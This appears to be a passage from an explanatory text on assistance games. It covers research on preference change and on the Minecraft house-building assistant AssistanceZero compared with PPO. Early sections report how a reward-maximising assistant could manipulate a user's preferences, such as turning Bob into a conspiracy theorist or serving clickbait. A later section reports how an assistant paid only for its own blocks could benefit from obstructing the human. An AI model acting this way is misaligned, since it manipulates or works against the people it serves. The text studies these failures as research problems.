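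Spizzirri objects that a system with several utilities still has to choose one action. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, and Spizzirri thinks asking every time is impractical at scale. But asking seems right for a choice as hard as the one about emigrating, and most requests are much easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Spizzirri also accepts fixed specifications for many bounded, monitored tools. The objection is much stronger against a general assistant that acts on its own for years. Spizzirri proposes instead a system whose values develop through continuing interaction, but whether anyone can build one is an open question.

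### When preferences react to the assistant

In the repeated game, the preferences can't depend on what the players do. For example, the owner's mood may depend on the weather but not on the music.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that learning can fail without this restriction. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and the players earn 1 if the assistant names the current preference. With hindsight, the players could ignore the rarest preference and give each of the others its own signal, which would earn an average of at least 2/3 per round. While they are learning, each signal can make the assistant name at most one preference with probability above 1/2, so there is always a preference that the assistant names with probability at most 1/2, whichever signal the human sends. An opponent who knows how the players choose can pick that preference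 every round and hold them to an average of 1/2. They then fall short of the hindsight strategy by at least 1/6 per round, however long they play.

Accepting 63% of the best possible reward doesn't always help. With ten preferences and nine signals, the best pair earns at least 0.9 per round, and 63% of 0.9 is about 0.57, still above 1/2.

Real people don't change their minds to defeat their assistants, so this proof doesn't show that learning will fail in practice. A more realistic worry, which Russell has raised, is that an assistant might nudge people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell coauthored, makes a formal case for this worry.

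In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want this, so the first one earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns +100. A system that adds up Bob's rewards as he experiences them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The repeated game adds up rewards in the same way, scoring each round by the θ of that round, which is harmless only if the assistant can't affect θ.

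Planning less far ahead removes some, but not all, of these incentives. A system that looks only one step ahead will still choose clickbait if it earns the most clicks now, even though it leaves users disillusioned later.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose preferences should count when a person changes:

| Standard | How it judges the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
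| Real-time | By what the person wants at each moment | Can reward changing the person |
| Final | By what the person wants at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | By what the person wanted at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | By what the person would have wanted without the assistant | Rules out helping people improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time | By current wants, which must develop as they would have without the assistant | Often allows only inaction |
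| Myopic | By the next step alone | Allows clickbait and limits usefulness |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | By whether every version of the person prefers the result to having no assistant | Often allows only inaction |

Sticking to the person's original preferences can cause harm, even though it may seem the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this original ambition will encourage him to become one, and will keep encouraging him even if he then finds that he hates the life.

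The unambiguously desirable standard allows some influence. A tutor could change what a student cares about if every version of the student would be at least as well off with the tutor as without. In Bob's case, however, the only policy that meets the standard is doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best behavior will work when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic that an assistant might still learn to make acceptable trade-offs. People manage to help friends whose wishes change without a complete theory of which wishes count. This hope is reasonable, but it means giving up the idea that the assistant can simply maximize a shared reward. Designers would first have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and learning θ more accurately wouldn't settle that. Carroll and colleagues found the same conflicts even when they assumed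 the system knew every reward function Bob or Derek might have.

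## The Minecraft house-building game, and why ordinary reinforcement learning fails in it

The results for the repeated game don't cover longer tasks such as building a house, which takes hundreds of moves. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this kind of task experimentally in their Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), where an assistant helps build a house whose plan only the human can see. When they trained the assistant with a standard reinforcement learning method, it learned to build almost nothing.

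### Earlier games had a handful of goals

In earlier assistance games, the assistant could go through the possible goals one at a time. The cooking games of Fisac and colleagues and Malik and colleagues had a short list of recipes. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) used a puzzle in which the human wanted one of four colored gems, and a simulated home with 6 to 12 possible household tasks. Its assistant kept a separate plan and probability for every goal, so it could apply Bayes' rule exactly.

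Ordinary reinforcement learning can work in a small assistance game. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two agents together with deep Q-learning, which uses past rewards to estimate how much each action is worth. The agents, each with five possible actions, moved around a 5×5 grid and had to collect all the objects of one kind and leave the other kind alone. Only the agent standing in for the human was shown which kind to collect.

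In one version, every move by the first agent reduced the pair's score by 0.4 points. That agent averaged 1.2 points alone and 3.6 with the assistant. An assistant that knew the goal from the start would have raised the score to 4.0, so the trained one had learned to infer the goal from its partner's movements. In another version, with lemons and plums, people played the first agent's role and also scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone.

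### A house as the hidden goal

MBAG takes place in a grid of 11×10×10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Players move one cell at a time, in any of six directions. A placement specifies a cell and a block type, so there are 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 placements, plus 1,100 breaks. Laidlaw and colleagues put the total at over 20,000 actions, which apparently includes handing blocks to the other player. Players can take only a small share of these actions at any moment, because their reach is limited and they can't, for example, break air.

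Handing over blocks matters in a second version of the game, where players have to gather their materials. Laidlaw and colleagues ran their experiments with unlimited blocks to make the assistant's job harder, since an assistant that could fetch materials would be useful without understanding the plan. An episode ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps. To make training practical, the researchers wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft.

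The plans come from houses that people designed for another project. In *CraftAssist*, Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) gave online workers 30 minutes each to build a house in Minecraft, with no further instructions and hundreds of block types to choose from. They collected 2,586 houses. They wanted to build a Minecraft assistant that obeys typed commands such as "go to the blue house", but MBAG uses only the houses. Each plan needs a gap of one block on every side, so a house can measure at most 9×8×8 cells. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank houses up to twice that size to fit, and they kept separate sets of houses for training and testing. Gensyn later used the setup for a public demo, described in *Introducing BlockAssist*, but no longer actively maintains it.

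### Where a number like 10⁴⁰⁰ comes from

The largest allowed house fills 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 cells. If each cell could hold any of the ten block types, there would be 10⁵⁷⁶ possible plans. Laidlaw and colleagues give a lower figure of over 10⁴⁰⁰, which is what 400 freely chosen cells would produce.

No computer can store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ plans, so the exact methods that worked for recipes can't be used here. Signaling the plan through actions would also be slow. Even if the two players had agreed on a code in which each of the roughly 12,000 ways to place, break, move or wait was a separate signal, the human would need about 98 signals to single out one plan.

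Most of those plans are random jumbles of blocks, but real houses follow patterns, which gives the assistant a chance of predicting what the human wants. If every plan were equally likely, a stone block in one cell would give no information about the next cell, and the assistant would have a one in ten chance of guessing its contents. In real houses, walls run straight and usually keep to one material, rooms are hollow, and one side of a roof tends to match the other. A few blocks can therefore show what belongs in dozens of other cells. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted goals that were complex but structured because they think human preferences in other areas are too.

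The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ also makes the game sound more varied than it is. The plans that come up are all from a collection of at most 2,586 houses, and an assistant could do well in training by memorizing them. Memorizing doesn't help with the separate test houses, so they measure whether an assistant can learn what houses are like from a couple of thousand examples and use this to help with a new one.

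### The reward

Let d(s, θ) be the edit distance between the current state and the plan, meaning the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn one into the other. The reward for a step is the amount by which this distance falls:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

(The published formula has the two terms the other way round, but the text around it makes clear that correct actions earn +1.)

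Suppose a wall lacks three stone blocks and the rest of the house is finished, so the distance is 3. If a player fills one of the gaps with stone, the distance falls to 2 and both players earn +1. If the player instead puts stone where the plan has an open doorway, the distance rises to 4, because someone will have to break that block, and both players earn −1. When both players act in the same step, the two effects add up.

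This reward avoids the problem of the vacuum robot that dumps out dirt to clean it up again. Breaking a correct block loses the point that the player earned by placing it, so repeatedly breaking and replacing it gains nothing. Apart from discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the total progress on the house.

If a correct block earns +1 and a mistake earns −1, placing a block that has probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. The assistant should therefore place a block when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and otherwise wait for more evidence.

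### What PPO achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method. PPO plays many episodes with its current policy, then adjusts the policy in small steps so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. It is model-free, so it doesn't predict what will happen next or plan ahead.

PPO builds well when it can see the plan. Working alone, it finished an average of 96% of a house within five minutes of play and 99% within ten.

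For the assistant, the plan was hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the human's policy, using a neural network that imitates recorded human players, so PPO only had to find a best response to it. They then tested each assistant with the same simulated human in 1,000 episodes, on houses that had not come up in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Share built by the assistant |
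|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |

Even the best of these saved the human only 9 actions out of 200. AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues developed next, built 27% of the house in the same test.

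PPO did better without memory, which is odd because the assistant faces a POMDP, where remembering earlier observations should help. But even without memory, the assistant can see some of what the human has done, because it observes the current building and which player last changed each cell. Memory probably made the network harder to train, and PPO never learned enough to benefit from it.

### Why the assistant learned to do nothing

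Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to noise in the reward. PPO can learn which actions are good only from the rewards that follow them, and in MBAG these rewards depend heavily on things other than those actions.

Some of the noise comes from the human. If the assistant places a correct block just as the human makes a mistake, both players receive 0, the same reward as if neither had acted. Rewards from later steps add more noise. The simulated human places or breaks 200 blocks in an episode of up to 1,500 steps, or about one every seven or eight steps. PPO used a discount factor of 0.95, which gives the steps after an action a total weight of about 20. The human's actions therefore add about two or three gains or losses to the single point that the assistant's own action can gain or lose.

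The hidden plan adds more noise, because a sensible guess can still turn out wrong. Suppose a certain block has a 60% chance of being correct. Placing it is worth 0.2 on average, but each attempt earns either +1 or −1. Even if the human stood still, the assistant would need roughly 100 attempts to tell an average of 0.2 from zero with reasonable confidence.

At the start of training, the assistant's guesses are much less accurate than that. If 5% of its blocks are correct, each block it places loses 0.9 reward on average, while doing nothing loses none. So the first clear pattern PPO can learn is that placing and breaking blocks usually loses reward, and it makes these actions rarer. This also leaves it without the experience it needs to learn when building would increase the reward.

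The assistants behaved much as this account predicts. Before Laidlaw and colleagues changed the training, the assistant trained with PPO either waited and wandered around or kept placing and breaking the same block. That loop earns almost exactly zero reward, about the same as standing still.

### Paying the assistant only for its own blocks

One way to reduce the noise is to reward the assistant only for blocks it places or breaks itself. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this but warn that it "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous".

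An assistant rewarded only for the blocks it places itself may benefit from keeping the human from building. Suppose a wall needs ten more blocks and the human would place half of them. The assistant gets a reward of 5 if it shares the work, and 10 if it gets in the human's way and places all ten blocks itself. Under the shared reward, both players get 10 whoever builds the wall. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks also has no reason to do anything whose only benefit is to make the human's work easier.

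The assistant that built 7.2% of the house was trained this way, so it wasn't really a solution to the assistance game. No PPO assistant trained with the shared reward built more than 2.2%.

Whenever the assistant put a block in a cell that belongs to the house, the extra training on block types pushed the network toward the type in the plan. The assistant could therefore learn from choosing the right place even when it chose the wrong material. This push was gradually reduced to zero over the first two million steps, so it mainly kept the assistant building while its guesses were still poor.

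### Testing the explanation

Laidlaw and colleagues also published results for 21 combinations of these and other training choices, so readers can check parts of their explanation separately.

If the human's share of the reward is a major source of noise, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks should help. In the best setup, this change raised the portion of the house the assistant built from 0.3% to 7.2%. But in the same setup with memory, the assistant contributed nothing useful under either reward, so noise from the human is at most part of the problem.

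The evidence that early guesses need protection is weaker than the main comparison suggests. In that comparison, adding the training on block types raised the assistant's share from 3.5% to 7.2%, but in the longer list, what appears to be the same starting setup has a share of 0.0%. If repeated training runs can differ by that much, a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one setup is better than another.

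Some failed assistants stopped building, but in one setup the assistant did more damage than good. This setup left out the bonus that PPO normally includes for keeping the choice of actions varied. The assistant's share was −14.4%, and the house ended up 62.4% complete, well below what the simulated human managed alone.

The amount of training may also matter. According to the published settings, the PPO assistants trained for about 5 million steps, compared with about 32 million for the PPO player that could see the plan and 8 million for AssistanceZero. Longer training might have improved the assistants, although an assistant that has stopped building would learn little from it.

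Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from the same noisy reward. In the most informative test, they therefore trained some of the PPO networks directly to predict which block belongs in each cell. This signal is much less noisy than the reward because the true plan is available during training.

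Adding this training didn't help. In the best setup, it reduced the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. Across five pairs of setups that differ only in this respect, it lowered the share in three and raised it by less than one percentage point in the other two.

This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that PPO fails only because nothing teaches it to predict the house. It is still compatible with the idea that prediction and action need to be separated. The extra training pushed the network to represent the house, but PPO still had to learn its policy from the reward, and nothing required that policy to use the representation. An assistant that predicts a cell should contain stone can calculate that placing stone there is probably worth +1, but PPO has no step for that calculation.

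## AssistanceZero: AlphaZero-style planning with a hidden goal

Laidlaw and colleagues next developed AssistanceZero, which extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm for board games. Unlike PPO, AssistanceZero simulates what could follow from its options before each move, based on predictions of the human's hidden goal and next action. It uses the results to choose a move and to train its policy.

### How AlphaZero learns chess

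AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself, starting with random moves and knowing only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search starts from these probabilities and improves on them by looking ahead.

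The search runs 800 simulations before each move in training. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position, favoring moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions, or that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the search adds the estimate to the running average of every move along the line. Moves that turn out well get more simulations, so the number of visits to each move becomes a better guide to which moves are good than the network's original probabilities.

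Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the positions that follow it look excellent. The search might use 60% of its simulations on the sacrifice. AlphaZero then trains the network to give the sacrifice a probability of 60% in that position, and trains the value estimate toward the result of the game. The next search starts from better proposals and finds even better moves.

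A good network makes a small search powerful. AlphaZero didn't lose any of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, the leading program, even though it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

### What an assistance game hides from the search

AlphaZero uses the rules of chess to work out which position follows a move and who has won at the end. An assistant in the Minecraft game knows the equivalent rules for moving and for placing and breaking blocks, but it can't calculate the next state, which also depends on what the human does, or the reward, which depends on the hidden plan.

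In chess, AlphaZero can use the same network to choose the opponent's moves because both players see the same board. This doesn't work in the Minecraft game, because only the human sees the plan.

AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict what it can't calculate. Its network is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from one step to the next, and it takes the whole history of states and actions as input. It has four outputs, or heads:

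- The policy head gives a probability for each of the assistant's actions.
- The value head estimates the discounted reward still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the plan.
- The human action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

The policy and value heads do the same work as in AlphaZero. The other two supply the missing information about θ and the human.

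### One simulation, step by step

A simulation starts from the real history h. At each point, it chooses the assistant action a with the highest score:

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q(h, a) is the average value of the earlier simulations that took this action, rescaled so that the lowest value seen at this point is 0 and the highest is 1. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploring, weighted by a constant c, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1. The bonus depends on the policy head's probability π(a | h), the total number of earlier visits N(h) to all actions at this point, and the number of visits N(h, a) to this one.

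Suppose there have been nine earlier visits, one of them to placing a stone block, which has a probability of 0.2. The bonus for stone is 0.2 × √9 / (1 + 1) = 0.3. The other options might look like this:

| Action | Probability | Earlier visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place stone | 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Place wood | 0.2 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

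An action with no visits gets the average value of all earlier visits, which is 0.43 here. The search tries wood next because wood has no visits yet. If visits to wood return low values, its average will fall and the search will return to stone.

The simulation then samples a human action from the human action head. If the head gives a 30% chance that the human will extend the wall, about 30% of simulations will include that action. The rules of the game determine the state that follows from both actions, and the simulation adds the actions and the new state to its imagined history. It then uses the goal head to estimate the reward for the step and repeats the process from the new state.

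Each simulation stops when it reaches a history that the search hasn't reached before. The network computes all four outputs for this history, and the search adds it to the tree as a new node. The search then passes the value back up the tree, adding the estimated reward at each step. If the estimated reward for the last step is 0.2 and the value head estimates that 3 more will follow, the action that led there is worth 0.2 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.05 in this simulation, where 0.95 is the discount factor.

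During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations, then samples an action with probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1.5. If three actions had 60, 30 and 10 visits, their probabilities would be about 70%, 25% and 5%.

The Minecraft game has so many possible actions that 100 simulations can't try every valid one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore split the choice into two stages. The search first chooses a type of action, such as moving, breaking or placing, by combining the probabilities, values and visit counts of all the actions of each type. If it chooses to place a block, it then applies the same formula to the possible locations and materials. AlphaZero adds random noise to the starting probabilities so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves, and AssistanceZero does this at both stages.

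### Scoring a move against 10⁴⁰⁰ plans

The estimated reward for a step is an average over all possible plans:

R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) p̂(θ | h′)

Here p̂(θ | h′) is the predicted probability of plan θ, given the imagined history h′ that includes the step. The sum has far too many terms to add up, but the reward for placing a block depends only on what the plan has in that cell. All plans with stone there, for example, give the same reward, so the search needs only their total probability. The goal head produces these totals, one for each of the ten block types in each cell, or 11,000 for the whole grid.

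Suppose a cell is empty, and the plan has stone there with probability p and air otherwise. Placing stone is then worth 2p − 1 on average, as calculated earlier, so p = 0.6 gives 0.2.

The calculation changes slightly if the cell might need a different material. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, putting the wrong material in a cell that should have a block earns 0, so placing stone is worth the probability of stone minus the probability of air. If the goal head gives 50% to stone, 30% to wood and 20% to air, placing stone is worth 0.3.

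The shortcut gives the exact average for a single step, but the separate totals omit correlations between cells. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the head gives each cell 50% stone and 50% wood, just as it would for a random mixture. To plan several blocks ahead, the search has to account for one stone block making the next more likely. It does this by having the network make new predictions from the imagined history after every imagined step.

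These new predictions also make the estimates noisier, because each estimate depends on which human action the simulation sampled. Suppose the chance of stone in a cell is now 0.6, and the human's next action will move it to either 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. Scoring the assistant's stone block after that action gives 0.8 in half the simulations and −0.4 in the other half. The average is still 0.2, but the search needs many simulations to find it.

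In Minecraft, each step's reward is the sum of one part from the human's action and one from the assistant's. Laidlaw and colleagues score the assistant's part with the prediction from before the step, which gives 0.2 every time. This doesn't change the average, because the assistant chooses without seeing θ or the human's simultaneous action, so its choice is not evidence about the plan. The human's part needs the prediction from after the step. If the head gave only a 10% chance of stone in a cell and the human then puts stone there, the human probably knows better. That block would score −0.8 under the old prediction and +0.9 under a new prediction of 95%.

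### Why waiting can be the best move

An assistant must act soon enough to help, but if it acts too soon, it may build the wrong thing. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a simpler construction task, where a helper that commits to a wrong goal incurs a large penalty when it later switches to another.

Suppose the human has begun a wall, and the plan either continues it for five more cells (probability 0.6) or leaves those cells empty (0.4). Filling all five now is worth 5 × 0.2 = 1 on average. But if the human's next action will show whether the wall continues, the assistant can wait and fill the cells only if it does. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average, ignoring the discount for delay.

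The search can discover the benefit of waiting because an imagined human action changes the predictions that follow it. In about 60% of the simulations that start with waiting, the sampled human action continues the wall, and the goal head gives the remaining cells a high probability of being filled. In the other simulations, it gives them a low probability, and the imagined assistant leaves them alone. If the search kept using the original probability of 0.6, the five blocks would be worth 1 whenever the assistant placed them, and waiting would gain nothing.

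QMDP, a method that needs less computation, also misses part of this value. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that QMDP treats the world as fully observable after the current step. An assistant using it would have no reason to act now in order to learn something, because the method assumes the assistant will soon know everything anyway.

In practice, AssistanceZero can't look far ahead. The human has so many possible actions that 100 simulations often sample different ones, and few imagined histories get more than a few steps long. AssistanceZero therefore has to get most of the benefit of knowing the plan through the value head, which can learn that histories with clear evidence about the house tend to lead to more reward.

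### Training the four heads

AssistanceZero alternates between playing and learning. It plays many games with the simulated human, choosing the assistant's moves by search, and then adjusts the network to reduce a loss with five parts. For each step t, the loss is:

λ₁ D(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V̂ − G)² − λ₃ log p̂(θ | h) + λ₄ D(p̂(θ | h) ‖ p̂_old(θ)) − λ₅ log p̂(aᴴ | h)

G is the discounted reward that the players actually earned from step t onward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The λs set the weight of each part:

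| Part of the loss | What it trains | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| D(π_search ‖ π) | The policy head to propose what the search chose | 1 |
| (V̂ − G)² | The value head to predict the reward that followed | 0.01 |
| −log p̂(θ \| h) | The goal head to predict the true plan | 3 |
| D(p̂(θ \| h) ‖ p̂_old(θ)) | The goal head not to move too far from its earlier predictions | rises from 0 to 30 |
| −log p̂(aᴴ \| h) | The human action head to predict what the human did | 1 |

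The goal head's part of the loss pushes it toward the answer Bayes' rule would give, even though it never applies the rule. If a cell turns out to be stone 70% of the time after a certain kind of history, predicting 70% gives an average loss of 0.61, while an overconfident prediction of 90% gives 0.76. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction for each cell is the Bayesian one, where the prior is the collection of training houses and the likelihood comes from the simulated human, but a real network isn't guaranteed to reach it.

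The part of the loss that keeps the goal head near its earlier predictions was included because the head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. AssistanceZero plays 256 games in parallel and collects 64 steps from each before updating the network. It learns from a store of the latest 262,144 steps, or 1,024 from each game. A full game lasts 1,500 steps, so the store covers only a few hundred houses at a time. The network could lower its loss by memorizing those houses and forgetting the rest, which may explain the overfitting.

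Training lasts 500 rounds of 16,384 steps each, or about 8.2 million steps. That is roughly 5,500 full-length games, with about 800 million simulations. For chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, with 800 simulations per move.

### Results with the simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero in the same way as PPO, with the same simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Share built by the assistant |
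|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero saved the human 42 actions and, unlike the best PPO assistant, trained on the true shared reward. The assistant built 27% of the house, partly replacing work the human would have done. The human built about 53% of the house, compared with 71% alone, so the pair together finished 9 percentage points more.

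Laidlaw and colleagues also removed two parts of the method, one at a time, in a smaller set of tests:

| Version | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.5% | 154 | 25.2% |
| Without memory | 69.0% | 192 | −0.6% |
| Without the link to earlier predictions | 76.8% | 167 | 18.1% |

The evidence for the link to earlier predictions is fairly weak. The margins of error are about ±5 percentage points, so 18.1% and 25.2% could reflect the same underlying performance.

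Without memory, AssistanceZero was as useless as the PPO assistants, even though it still had a goal head and a search. Removing the memory also removed two of the network's eight main layers, which may have contributed. PPO, in contrast, did slightly better without memory than with it. AssistanceZero's training gives its network a direct signal for learning what to remember, because the true plan is the target for its goal prediction at every step. But PPO did not improve when Laidlaw and colleagues gave it the same kind of training, so neither memory nor goal prediction is enough by itself.

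### Search as a teacher

The trained assistant did just as well without search. When its policy head chose every move in a single pass through the network, as PPO does, it still built 27.3% of the house. The advantage over PPO must therefore come from training.

The search gives the policy a much less noisy training signal than the reward does. PPO needs roughly 100 attempts to learn that a block with a 60% chance of being right is worth placing, whereas the search takes that probability from the goal head and calculates the average reward immediately.

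This probably also keeps AssistanceZero from failing the way PPO did, when the assistant stopped building and so stopped learning how to build. Early in training, the goal head's predictions are uncertain for most cells, so the search may well favor waiting. But the simulated human keeps building, and each step provides new data for training the goal head to predict the plan. Once the goal head can predict some blocks with confidence, the search will assign a higher value to placing them than to waiting.

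Other work on search supports this explanation. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched its search on and off at different stages across eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots and a small version of Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and the full method got 100%:

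| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| To produce the policy's lessons | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and during the test | 100% |

Most of the gain came from searching during training. Searching at test time was crucial only in Go and in a task where a robot arm has to swing itself upright. The search during training often didn't have to be deep, and looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Go. AssistanceZero's short imagined histories may therefore limit it less than they seem to.

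Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) found a similar difference when they introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero kept getting stronger with longer searches in Go, but in Atari video games its policy played well with no search at all. The researchers suggest that by the end of training, the policy had absorbed the benefits of the search.

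Search during play clearly helps in Hanabi, a card game where players cooperate to play cards in order, but each player sees only the others' cards and relies on hints about their own. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained players by reinforcement learning without search, then let one of the two players search during the game. A weak pair improved from 15.4 points to 19.3 out of 25, while a strong pair gained less, going from 24.1 to 24.5. These players had never trained on the results of a search, so training had not already given them its benefits.

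The Minecraft result therefore doesn't show that search is useless to a finished assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues used only 20 simulations per move in the test, about as many as a modest graphics card can run in real time, and a longer search might find better moves. The policy had also already practiced with the same simulated human during training. Search might help more with an unfamiliar partner, but it would rely on the same learned predictions. When Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero in unfamiliar mazes, search during the test helped only slightly, and only with a very accurate model.

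### Related ways to plan without seeing everything

AssistanceZero combines ideas from several earlier methods, which differ mainly in how they deal with what the player can't see.

MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and good moves without being told the rules. Its model is deterministic, so it predicts a single future for each sequence of its own moves. This suits chess, but if a Minecraft assistant waits, the human might do many different things, and each would give different evidence about the house they want. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random outcomes for later work and didn't apply their method to games with hidden information. AssistanceZero uses the known rules of Minecraft and learns to predict only θ and the human's actions, sampling those actions anew in each simulation.

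Malik and colleagues had adapted the search method POMCP to their cooking games. Silver and Veness introduced the original version in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. Like AssistanceZero, it builds a search tree of histories, but it starts each simulation by sampling a complete hidden state from the current belief. In Minecraft, this would mean picking one house and treating it as the human's goal. They proved that the search approaches the optimal policy as the number of simulations grows, provided the belief is correct.

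POMCP would have difficulty representing the belief in Minecraft. It represents a belief as a collection of sampled states. After each real step, it simulates that step from the samples and keeps the results that match what happened. In the cooking games, the samples were sure to include the right recipe, but a collection of sampled houses would almost never include the right one out of 10⁴⁰⁰. Nearly all of the sampled houses would soon be inconsistent with the human's actions.

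AssistanceZero avoids this because its network predicts what the human will do and what each cell contains directly from the history, so it never chooses a complete house. Silver and Veness had considered simulating from histories in this way, but thought it usually took more computation and was harder to program. AssistanceZero learns what would otherwise have to be programmed, but it still needs more computation. It manages about 20 simulations per move in real time, while POMCP can run hundreds of thousands per second in simple games.

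Learning the belief from recorded play is similar to the approach of Hu and colleagues, who trained a network to predict a player's own hidden cards from the history of the game, then sampled possible hands from it during the search. Their network predicts each card based on the ones already predicted, so it can represent which cards are likely to occur together. AssistanceZero's goal head predicts every cell separately, which is simpler and is enough to calculate the reward of a single step.

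In standard Hanabi, the learned belief gave about 90% of the improvement from exact calculation in less than a quarter of the time. With seven cards per hand instead of five, the exact method ran out of memory, but the learned one still worked. *BetaZero* (2023) had also applied AlphaZero's learning and search to problems with hidden information, by planning over beliefs, and outperformed leading POMDP methods on several tasks. AssistanceZero adds a way to do this when the hidden information is another player's goal and the main evidence is that player's actions.

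### What training requires

AssistanceZero needs a simulator that can run millions of steps, because nobody could play thousands of long games with an untrained assistant.

It also needs a large collection of sample goals, with a way to calculate the reward for each. The assistant never sees the true plan while it plays, but the training process uses the plan to score every step and to correct the goal head. This is easy for houses, because the plan shows which blocks are right, but it would be much harder for an assistant that helped people plan their careers.

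This requirement brings back part of the problem of specifying what people want. The designers have to produce goals that resemble those of real users, and score them correctly, because the training collection serves as the assistant's prior, though they don't have to know which goal a particular user has. The worry that a prior will rule out the true goal is less severe here, because the goal head always gives every block type at least a tiny probability in every cell, so no house is ruled out completely. It can still give a high probability to the wrong blocks when the user's house is unlike any in the training collection.

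Finally, training needs a fixed model of the human. The goal head learns from the simulated human's actions, so if real people build in a different order or make different mistakes, the same actions will indicate different goals. Hu and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in Hanabi, where their belief network had learned from players who didn't search. When both players searched, each made moves unlike those the other's network had learned from, and their score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. A person differs much more from a program that imitates one than these players differed from players who didn't search.

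## The simulated human the assistant trains with

How AssistanceZero interprets a person's actions depends on the simulated human it trained with. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the plan has a block in a certain cell, and the person then puts one there. In training, the simulated human placed a block like this half the time when it was in the plan, and once in 1,000 times by mistake when it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the assistant should be 98% sure that the block belongs there. But if real people make this mistake 5% of the time, the correct figure is 53%. An assistant trained with a simulated human that makes too few mistakes may therefore confidently treat a real person's misplaced block as the start of a wall and keep building it.

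Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight simulated humans, all of which could see the plan.

### Eight simulated builders

Two of the eight human models maximize reward. Both learned to build houses alone, one through PPO and the other through AlphaZero. The PPO model also got a bonus for varying its actions, which makes it approximately noisily rational.

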